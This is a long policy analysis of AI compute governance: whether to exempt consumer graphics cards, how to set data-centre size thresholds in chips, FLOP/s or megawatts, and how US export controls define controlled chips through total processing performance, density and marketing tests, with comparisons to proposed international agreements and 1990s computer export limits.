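The Clipper chip and the EU proposal both involved giving someone access to what people tell each other, whereas a rule on AI could require measuring only the amount of calculation. If a graphics card recorded only how many hours it ran at full speed, most people would mind that far less than a scanner in their messaging app.

A high meter reading does not show what a card was used for. A card that ran at full capacity for a month might have been training a model, rendering an animated film or folding proteins for a volunteer science project. To find out, someone would have to ask the owner and then probably look at the programs and files. Baker and colleagues describe the same escalation for data centres, where an unclear finding leads to a request for clarification, then a closer investigation and, if necessary, more intrusive checks. A company can assign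 staff to deal with these, but in a home the later steps amount to a search. The privacy argument is therefore weaker against metering alone than against scanning, but it applies again whenever the regulator wants to act on a reading.

Neither of the two American cases involved a legal duty backed by penalties. The Clipper chip was voluntary for the public, and the limiter was a commercial choice Nvidia could drop when it stopped being useful. A government that required a lock in every graphics card and prosecuted people for removing it might do better. Phones and game consoles already have locks that stop most owners from running unapproved software, although determined hobbyists keep attacking them.

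Three failures or near-failures are also a small sample, and one skewed against controls on personal devices. Some such controls have worked for decades, and hardly anyone minds them. Many colour copiers and image editors will not reproduce banknotes, because their makers built in a detector at the request of central banks. But a banknote has a fixed design that the central banks chose, and honest users lose almost nothing when a copier blocks it. Training an AI model has no such fixed appearance, and it is usually legal.

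These differences weaken the analogy most on privacy. The analogy is stronger for the practical difficulties, since a regulator would still have to reach millions of owners, deal with cards sold before the rule, and keep a control working on machines in their homes.

### The case for reaching further down

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out personal devices has a drawback. They limit their proposals to the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, but say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. One copy of a stolen model running on a few dozen chips could help someone plan a cyberattack. Some capable models already run on home computers, and hardware that only industry can afford today may be consumer hardware in a few years.

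Home machines also contain a lot of computing power in total. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have the same peak speed as 33 H100s. If every card sold in 2025 had been that fast, the year's sales would have equalled nearly 15 million H100s, compared with about 20 million H100-equivalents in all the world's AI data centres. Most buyers choose much slower cards, so the real figure is far lower. But if only one card in twenty was that fast, those cards would equal about 0.7 million H100s, not far below CoreWeave's whole fleet. Ordinary home internet connections make it hard to use the cards together, though that may change.

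Baker and colleagues reply that checking small-scale use could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and that the methods would have to be more precise. The second point matters because inspectors usually check a sample. Imagine a site with 100,000 AI chips, where inspectors pick 300 at random and can tell for certain whether each is doing forbidden work. If 1,000 chips are breaking the rule, the inspectors have a 95% chance of hitting at least one:

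1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.95

If only 33 chips are breaking the rule, the exponent falls to 33 and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 9%. To get back to 95%, the inspectors would have to check about 8,700 chips, 29 times as many.

Enforcing rules on personal devices through random inspections would require searching a very large number of homes. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 100 million households each lend one fast gaming card to a forbidden project, giving it about as much computing power as 1,000 H100s. Inspectors choosing homes at random would need to search about 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one participant, and nearly everyone they searched would be innocent. Police would instead follow tips and purchase records, which would greatly reduce the number of searches but require someone to keep records of who buys graphics cards and what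 they do online.

Other methods also become less effective at this scale. Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and staff interviews, which work because a large project employs many people who might talk, whereas a small one may need only a few trusted friends. Power measurements can miss a small job because its power use may fall within their margin of error. Only two of the paper's six approaches might work for small-scale use of frontier models: security features inside the chip, and devices that record the traffic between chips. In a home, both would mean putting a monitor in or beside the owner's machine, as the Clipper chip did with telephones.

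A regulator could ask the owner of a warehouse full of gaming graphics cards to report without learning anything about people who own one card each. A much lower reporting threshold would be a problem, because anyone who wants to verify what a few tens of AI chips are doing also has to rule out secret collections of 100 gaming cards, and a large internet café may have that many.

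## Setting the size at which a data centre is covered

A rule that exempts personal devices must still set the size at which a data centre is covered. Published thresholds for AI hardware range from 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, to about 100,000, which draw some 128 megawatts. They are also based on different measures, including computing speed, number of chips, memory, network links and electric power.

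### Thresholds on models and thresholds on sites

A threshold on a model usually uses total FLOP. It applies to any model whose training took more than, say, 10^25 FLOP, wherever the developer trained it and however long that took. A threshold on a site applies to the hardware, whatever the hardware is doing, and often uses FLOP/s. The two are related:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

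The table below rounds the H100's 16-bit speed to 10^15 FLOP/s and assumes that training achieves 40% of it. The power figures cover only the servers, not cooling.

| H100s | Power | Peak FLOP/s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 10^18 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
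| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10^19 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 10^20 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

For example, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

At the 30% used earlier to estimate GPT-4's training time, every run would take a third longer.

A regulator that sets a threshold only for the compute used to train a model has nothing to inspect before training starts, and afterwards depends on the developer to report the total. If it sets a threshold only for the size of a data centre, it would treat a cluster that selects advertisements like one that trains frontier models, and it would miss a slow training run on a smaller cluster. With both thresholds, inspectors would know which data centres to inspect and which training runs to look for.

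The two lines have to fit together. Suppose a regulator wants a run of 10^25 FLOP to take at least a year on any site it doesn't cover. The site line can then be no higher than about 800 H100s:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 790

The same calculation gives about 80 chips for a model line of 10^24 and about 8,000 for 10^26.

### What each measure misses

Total training FLOP leaves out inference, so a company that only runs finished models never reaches a training threshold, however many users it serves. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation for each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

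A threshold in FLOP/s covers inference as well as training, and a regulator can calculate a site's figure from an inventory of its chips and their specification sheets. But the measure doesn't account for how long the site will run, and it doesn't distinguish 10,000 chips doing unrelated jobs from 10,000 training one model.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than anything else, but chips differ in computing power. A limit of 10,000 chips would allow about 25,000 H100-equivalents if they were Nvidia's GB200 accelerators and only about 6,700 if they were Amazon's Trainium2. For a similar reason, Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing in terms of "high-end" chips and don't tie it to any current model.

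Accelerator memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can hold. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to store a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. A site far too slow to train such a model could still run a copy of it. Chips of the same speed can also have different amounts of memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so ten H200s have more memory than sixteen H100s. A limit based on memory alone would be too lenient for sites with fast chips that have little memory, which can still train smaller models.

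Network speed distinguishes a training cluster from chips that merely share a building. If a model has 70 billion weights and every training step produces a two-byte correction for each one, each step produces 140 gigabytes to send. Sending that takes about 11 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, 45 seconds at 25 gigabits, and almost 19 minutes over a one-gigabit home connection. Inference needs much less traffic between servers, so a threshold based on network speed could miss a large inference site. It could also miss training methods designed to exchange data rarely.

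Power is the easiest measure for outsiders to check, because grid contracts, permits and meters record it. But meter readings don't distinguish AI chips from bitcoin miners, and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Twenty megawatts can run about 16,000 H100s, or enough of the TPUs that Anthropic ordered to match the computing power of about 28,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate.

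### Counting in 8 bits or 16

Regulators who set the threshold in operations per second also have to specify whether they are counting operations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so under a rule that covers sites above 10^19 operations per second, a site could have about 10,100 H100s without being covered if the count is at 16 bits, but only about 5,050 if it is at 8 bits.

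President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second", but did not specify how many bits each number had. A site with 60,000 H100 chips would have been below the threshold in 16-bit operations and above it in 8-bit operations.

One solution is total processing performance, the measure in US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. It gives nearly the same result for an H100 at 16 bits and at 8 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the lowest site threshold discussed here on this measure. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American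 non-profit, and define a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Total FLOP has the same ambiguity, since a developer who trains in 8 bits can do about twice as many operations in the same time. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by using shorter numbers. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit training at 50% of peak speed. The table's figure of five years assumes 16-bit training at 40%. A regulator who relied on the table could overestimate the time needed by a factor of two and a half.

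### The lines proposed for AI

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals for an international agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has only a model threshold, a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) each have two thresholds for models and two for data centres. In each pair, an operator needs a licence above the lower threshold, and anything above the higher one is banned.

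The last column of the next table shows how long a data centre just below each size threshold, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to reach the corresponding model threshold.

| Proposal or rule | Site line | H100s, 16-bit | Model line | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
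| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips | Thousands | None | – |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on the model | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |

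The executive order's threshold for sites did little to support its threshold for models. A developer could have trained a reportable model in a month on a cluster just too small to report, so the government depended on the developer to declare the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The site threshold in *A Narrow Path* gives much more support, because reaching the model threshold on a site too small to be covered would take eight years, and almost nobody would wait that long. Under Aguirre's thresholds, a patient developer could reach the model threshold within a year on an unlicensed site.

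These times assume that the site threshold and the model threshold use the same numerical precision. If a regulator measured sites by their 16-bit speed but counted every 8-bit training operation in full, the times would halve.

The executive order required a report on data centres with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, while Aguirre would forbid data centres at the same threshold. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data, has roughly fifteen times that capacity.

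Baker and colleagues set the threshold at "thousands" of chips to track the compute that near-frontier developers use. They wanted to spare consumer hardware and to avoid a threshold so high that it might miss future models that threaten national security. They say a threshold in the hundreds of thousands might also be practical, since frontier developers were already close to that scale in early 2025.

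### Megawatt lines in American law

Electricity law uses megawatts because it governs who pays for new power lines and generators. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 applies above 20 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* reports that New York's governor signed an order in July 2026 withholding permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the state completes an environmental review. A committee text of H.R. 9340, a federal bill that the House has since passed, uses 100 megawatts of peak demand (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

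The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is harder to classify. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, as Neenan reported in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the version released in September, which had two definitions. The rules on charges for using transmission lines set no minimum size, while the protections for other electricity customers began at 20 megawatts.

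Accounts of the final law leave the second definition in doubt. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports a 20-megawatt threshold in the version that passed the Senate. Two cryptocurrency news sites describe the signed law. Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* says it sets no consumption threshold, but this may refer only to the transmission rules. Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026) cites the enrolled text and mentions no threshold in its account of the customer protections. It also gives a different section number and shorter deadlines than the September draft, so Congress changed this part of the bill. It is safest to treat the 20-megawatt threshold as a feature of the September draft. For transmission charges, the federal energy regulator has to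 decide which customers qualify.

The last column below assumes that a site is full of H100s and that cooling takes 10 to 30% of its power.

| Law or bill | Line | What counts towards it | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's POWER Act | Above 20 MW | One development | 11,000 to 14,000 |
| Affordability and Jobs Act, September version | 20 MW | All sites under common ownership or control | 11,000 to 14,000 |
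| New York's order | 50 MW | One data centre | 27,000 to 35,000 |
| H.R. 9340 | 100 MW | One site or campus | 55,000 to 71,000 |

Any of these thresholds would suit a rule aimed at the biggest AI sites, but they would be far too high for some of the proposed treaties. For example, a data centre full of H100s that had just reached 20 megawatts would already exceed the computing speed at which *A Narrow Path* would impose its ban.

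A regulator could borrow two details from the September version. It covered a project built in phases if the finished project could reasonably be expected to reach 20 megawatts. Without such a provision, a developer could add chips in stages and argue each time that the site was still small. The September version also excluded computers that merely support another business, such as those that run a factory.

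H.R. 9340 covers only customers who request or sign a supply contract after the law takes effect. That may be fair for deciding who pays for a new substation, but an AI rule should probably not copy this limit, because it would leave out most existing compute.

### What counts as one site

An owner of six 19-megawatt data centres has 114 megawatts in total. H.R. 9340 would cover none of them because no single site reaches 100 megawatts. The September version of the Affordability and Jobs Act would have covered all six.

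The AI proposals differ in the same way. Executive Order 14110 applied only if the machines were in one data centre and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, so a company that split its chips between two sites could have stayed below the threshold at both. Baker and colleagues count chips at different sites as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

Scher and colleagues count chips together if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work together on a job. They chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Their definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so if three university laboratories each keep an eight-H100 server in the same building, the building has 24 H100s and is over the line, even though each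 laboratory alone would be under it. A landlord who rents space to many small customers could also end up over the line.

A developer can avoid a rule based only on ownership by renting from several cloud companies that are each below the threshold. The practical answer may be to count both the chips at one site and the chips under one company's control, and to apply the rule if either total is too high.

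### What a high or a low line would cover

The next table gives rough figures for different size thresholds. The second column is based on Scher and colleagues' price for 2025, about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The third shows the largest training run that a site just below the threshold could finish in 90 days. The last uses Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which cover data centres of every kind.

| Line in H100s | Cost of the chips | Largest 90-day run below the line | Data centres above roughly this size |
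|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | More than 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 335 to 1,325 |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 110 to 225 |

A threshold of 100,000 H100s would cover little beyond the largest technology companies and a few AI specialists. These companies have lawyers and compliance staff, and their sites are too large to overlook. But in three months, a site just below the threshold could perform about fifteen times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. The threshold would therefore work reasonably well for a register of the very largest projects but poorly for a limit on training.

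With a threshold of 10,000, a developer could still train a model the size of GPT-4 in about two months at a data centre too small to be covered. The rule would also cover hundreds of sites, including those of smaller cloud companies and some with government computers.

If the threshold were 1,000 H100s, a cluster just below it could still complete a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues give that figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. The rule would cover national research computers and well-funded start-ups. The French project that trained the Lucie model used the equivalent of about 270 H100s. A cluster just large enough for that project would fall below Aguirre's threshold for a licence but would need one under *A Narrow Path*.

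A threshold of 16 chips would cover university departments, hospitals and young companies that spend half a million dollars on hardware. Start-ups that rent their chips would be less affected, because the cloud company would be responsible for the site. A very low threshold could therefore push small users to rent from the large companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

For a national reporting law, a threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 H100s looks easier to defend than either end of the range. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take most of a year or longer at a site below the threshold, and nearly all university departments would be exempt. A treaty meant to stop training at 10^24 FLOP would need a much lower threshold, since 1,000 H100s can do that much computation in a month.

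### Why Scher and colleagues go down to 16 chips

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22 FLOP. They set these limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect developers to keep getting better models from the same amount of computation. Two well-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took only about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively.

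Scher and colleagues base the size threshold on their model limits, and it covers any group of chips with more than 16 H100s' worth of either speed or memory. They estimate that 16 H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so small experiments remain possible without supervision, but a forbidden run would take two years. They added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small groups of chips.

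Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold that would spare hobbyists. Very few individuals own hardware equivalent to 16 H100s, and they say nobody would reach the threshold by keeping a few old games consoles. That is true for most private individuals, but a business might reach it with gaming cards. By Baker and colleagues' figures, about 48 high-end gaming cards match 16 H100s, so an animation studio with 50 would be covered unless the definition of an AI chip excluded them. Scher and colleagues include graphics processors in their definition and acknowledge that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other chips.

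Their draft also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement, but the 16-chip line protects this limit less well. The limit is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, and on the same assumptions a developer could pass it after 73 days with 16 unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and note that many have openly released weights. Retraining every weight of the largest ones would take more memory than 16 H100s have, but the chips could handle smaller models or training methods that need less memory.

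Running a dangerous model takes even fewer chips than training one. The agreement focuses on training because it is meant to stop development before such a model exists. If such a model already existed, it could quite possibly run on 16 chips, as many could, and Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would then have to be more invasive.

The main practical objection to a 16-chip threshold is that authorities may not find sites that small. Koopmanschap and Barten, who don't argue for any particular threshold, conclude that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times that size. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They think sites of 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They call all their numbers guesses. They chose 16 partly because a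 lower threshold would be even harder to enforce, though they think the coalition might eventually have to lower it to 8.

They also describe a version in which the size threshold falls in stages. Countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller ones to follow. Intelligence services would have time to improve their methods before the threshold reached small sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would have the same time to hide chips. They cite as a precedent the 1963 test ban treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them.

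## Defining controlled chips so that consumer hardware stays out

Unlike a rule on data centres, which applies to a building with thousands of chips, a rule on chip sales applies to each chip, often before the seller knows where it will end up. The sales rule therefore has to separate gamers from cloud companies by the definition of the chip rather than the size of the site. That is hard because the two may be buying nearly the same thing. Nvidia builds the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, around the same silicon design, and the gaming card is faster.

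Most practical experience with defining controlled chips comes from American export controls, which restrict the chips that companies may ship to China and some other countries. A treaty body that tracked chips from the factory would need a similar definition, and so would a government that licensed domestic purchases.

### Speed, density and marketing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issued its first limits on AI chips in October 2022. They covered only chips that were fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then developed data-centre chips with slower links for Chinese customers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS prevented this workaround in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed requirement. That change also removed what had kept gaming cards outside the rule, since they lack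 fast links.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) measures speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the figure because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately on specification sheets. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, which for the H100 is 15,832, at 8 bits.

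Nvidia calculates the advertised speeds of its gaming cards as if half the numbers in a table were zeros that the chip can skip, which doubles the apparent speed. BIS doesn't count this gain, so advertised speeds often need adjusting before they are compared with its threshold.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with non-flat transistors, usually made at 16 nanometres or finer, and excludes separate memory chips. The H100 has 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller data-centre chips working together. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for this reason, but the lower threshold alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming cards. The density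 test spares the old chips because they get less speed out of each square millimetre. To spare gaming cards, BIS asks whether the maker "designed or marketed" the chip for use in data centres.

These are the resulting requirements for shipments to China:

| | Data-centre chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Never |
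| Notice to BIS | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| Neither | Anything slower or less dense | TPP below 4,800 |

Nvidia soon had a new data-centre chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia would have had to give notice if the chip's TPP had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2.

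According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge how a maker designed or marketed a chip by looking for data-centre features, such as a socket for very fast connections, and by reading press releases and data sheets. Their judgement can matter more than the chip's speed. By Nvidia's specifications, the L4 has a TPP of 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it needs a full licence, while the faster RTX 4070 Ti has a TPP of 2,564 and needs none. Without the marketing test, even the RTX 4070, a mid-range card that cost $599 at launch, would have needed a full licence, since it has a TPP of 1,864 and a density of 6.3.

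A maker can't avoid the controls by mounting several slow chips on one circuit board, because total processing performance (TPP) is calculated for the whole board. But four gaming cards plugged into one computer count as four separate products.

The notice requirement is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter needs a written purchase order, may not sell to military users, and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale, and the exporter can't use the exception unless they approve. CSET therefore calls this an expedited licence, and notes that the standard of review was unknown. Exporters could ship the same gaming cards to many other countries, such as Vietnam, without giving notice. BIS (2024) later created a separate exception for shipments that need no notice.

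### Gaming cards on either side of 4,800

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, is about 10% above the line. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second for it, of which half count:

1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 = 5,284

In late 2023 Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market, with an advertised figure of 1,177:

1,177 ÷ 2 × 8 = 4,708

That is 2% below the threshold. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reports that Nvidia cut the number of processing cores but left gaming performance mostly intact.

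Nvidia did much the same with the next generation. SlashGear gives 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for its Chinese version, the RTX 5090D. Nvidia quotes these speeds at 4 bits, so the multiplier is 4.

| Card | TPP | Distance from 4,800 | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 10% above | 1.01 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 2% below | 1.01 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 40% above | 1.79 |
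| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 1% below | 1.79 |
| RTX 5090D V2, from leaks | 4,750 | 1% below | 1.34 |

The notice exception did little for the cards BIS wrote it for. The full RTX 4090 and 5090 were eligible, but SlashGear describes both as blocked and not officially available in China. Either BIS turned the requests down or Nvidia preferred not to depend on a review with no published standard.

A limit aimed at a data-centre chip, the H20, apparently also caught a gaming card, the RTX 5090D. The card complied with the 2023 thresholds but reportedly left the market within months of its launch in early 2025. In April 2025, the US government had told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China because of how fast it could move data. Memory speed matters for inference because the chip reads the model's weights for every word it generates. SlashGear describes a new limit of 1.4 terabytes per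 second for the Chinese market, which is not among the 2023 thresholds. The RTX 5090D exceeded it, and the leaked replacement had less memory on a narrower connection.

BIS relaxed the rules for data-centre chips in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that officials now judge licence applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's specifications, so BIS seems to have chosen the limit to suit an existing chip. Nvidia, by contrast, had designed its gaming cards for China to meet a limit already in place.

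The thresholds that keep consumer hardware out of the controls have probably not changed. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* still lists them as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 in its summary of a February 2025 correction. The official summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, lists no change to them. This rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. If the 2023 exclusion still stands, most gaming cards can go to those countries without a licence, because a card below 4,800 isn't legally an advanced chip.

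### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control whole computers by speed. In the early 1990s, its export rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers being processed, much as TPP is. A computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer until 1994, when the government raised the threshold to 1,500.

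In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost anything, and a few hostile countries almost nothing. Between them was a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, for which exporters needed a licence above a certain speed. White House announcements and reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, record how those limits changed:

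| Announced | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, which means that it doubled about every 16 months.

Congress made the limits slower to adjust. After American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to this group of countries. The president could raise the notice level only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months. In autumn 1999 the level was still 2,000, and desktop computers had reached it. In an advertisement, Apple surrounded its new Power Mac G4 with tanks and joked that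 the government considered it a weapon.

GAO also criticised the increases. Officials had based the 1995 limits mainly on a Stanford study, which concluded that the government could no longer control computers that were small, cheap and sold in large numbers. GAO objected in 1998 that the study offered too little evidence for this, and in 2001 that the government had not properly examined what foreign militaries could do with the faster machines. Officials were raising the limits to follow the market, without a separate estimate of the danger that they could have used to decide when to stop.

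GAO also concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual computers, and a buyer could link many slower ones to reach the restricted speed. Raising the thresholds could not fix this. BIS added a performance density criterion in 2023 to address the same problem, but only for data-centre chips.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance and set the threshold at 0.75. In the text that BIS published in October 2023, the threshold is 70, over 90 times as high.

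The limit for gaming cards, which used to affect one expensive model, could also come to affect a whole range. The RTX 4080 of 2022 has a TPP of about 3,120, and the RTX 5080 of 2025 has about 3,602, an increase of 15%. At that rate, Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card would reach the limit of 4,800 after two more generations, probably around 2029.

In the 1990s, ordinary computers were catching up with the machines that officials cared about, but AI chips for data centres are now pulling away from gaming cards, which helps regulators. The H100 has three times the TPP of the RTX 4090. By Epoch AI's count, each accelerator in Nvidia's GB200 systems equals 2.53 H100s, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000, six times that of the RTX 5090. BIS also has separate thresholds for the two markets, so it could, for instance, raise the one for gaming cards from 4,800 to 8,000 without freeing any data-centre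 chips from controls.

### An exemption for small orders

The Biden administration tried exempting buyers by quantity in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and BIS described its target as the spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. An exception called Low Processing Performance let a buyer in most countries, though not China, receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence:

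26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The exception would have let universities, hospitals and small companies order chips as before. Their orders would not have counted towards the rule's national caps, roughly 50,000 H100s over three years for most countries.

An allowance of 1,700 H100s is far more than any household needs. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 170 days, which is enough for serious training. A buyer could also order again the next year, and a group with ten front companies could collect 17,000 in one year unless somebody checked where the chips ended up.

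A limit on quantity can also restrict consumer sales if it is the only exemption. Suppose an importer orders 10,000 RTX 4090s for computer shops, a total of about 53 million TPP. That is twice the yearly allowance, although each card is going to a different gamer. The importer would need a licence, or the government would need a register of who bought the cards, which an exemption for consumers should avoid.

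Nobody saw how the exception would work in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the exception for small orders.

The decision not to enforce the rule may have had the side effect of letting foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). One industry source guessed that hundreds of thousands had gone abroad this way. Nvidia said it could not have shipped them, because the Commerce Department had already required it, by letter, to get licences. BIS published guidance on 31 May 2026 to close the gap and maintained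 that the requirements had applied since 2023.

The November 2026 rule also uses a quantity limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Capacity at linked data centres counts together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the computing power a data centre supplies, so an importer with a warehouse of boxed gaming cards would not reach it.

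### How each exemption goes wrong

| Exempt by | Who escapes | Who gets caught | How it shows in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Buyers who combine many cards below the line | Gamers, once ordinary cards pass it | Special models 1 or 2% below the limit |
| Marketing | Companies that put gaming cards in servers | Small firms that want one slow server card | Workshops that rebuild gaming cards for servers |
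| Quantity | Groups that split their orders | Importers and shops with thousands of customers | New companies whose orders stop just short of the limit |

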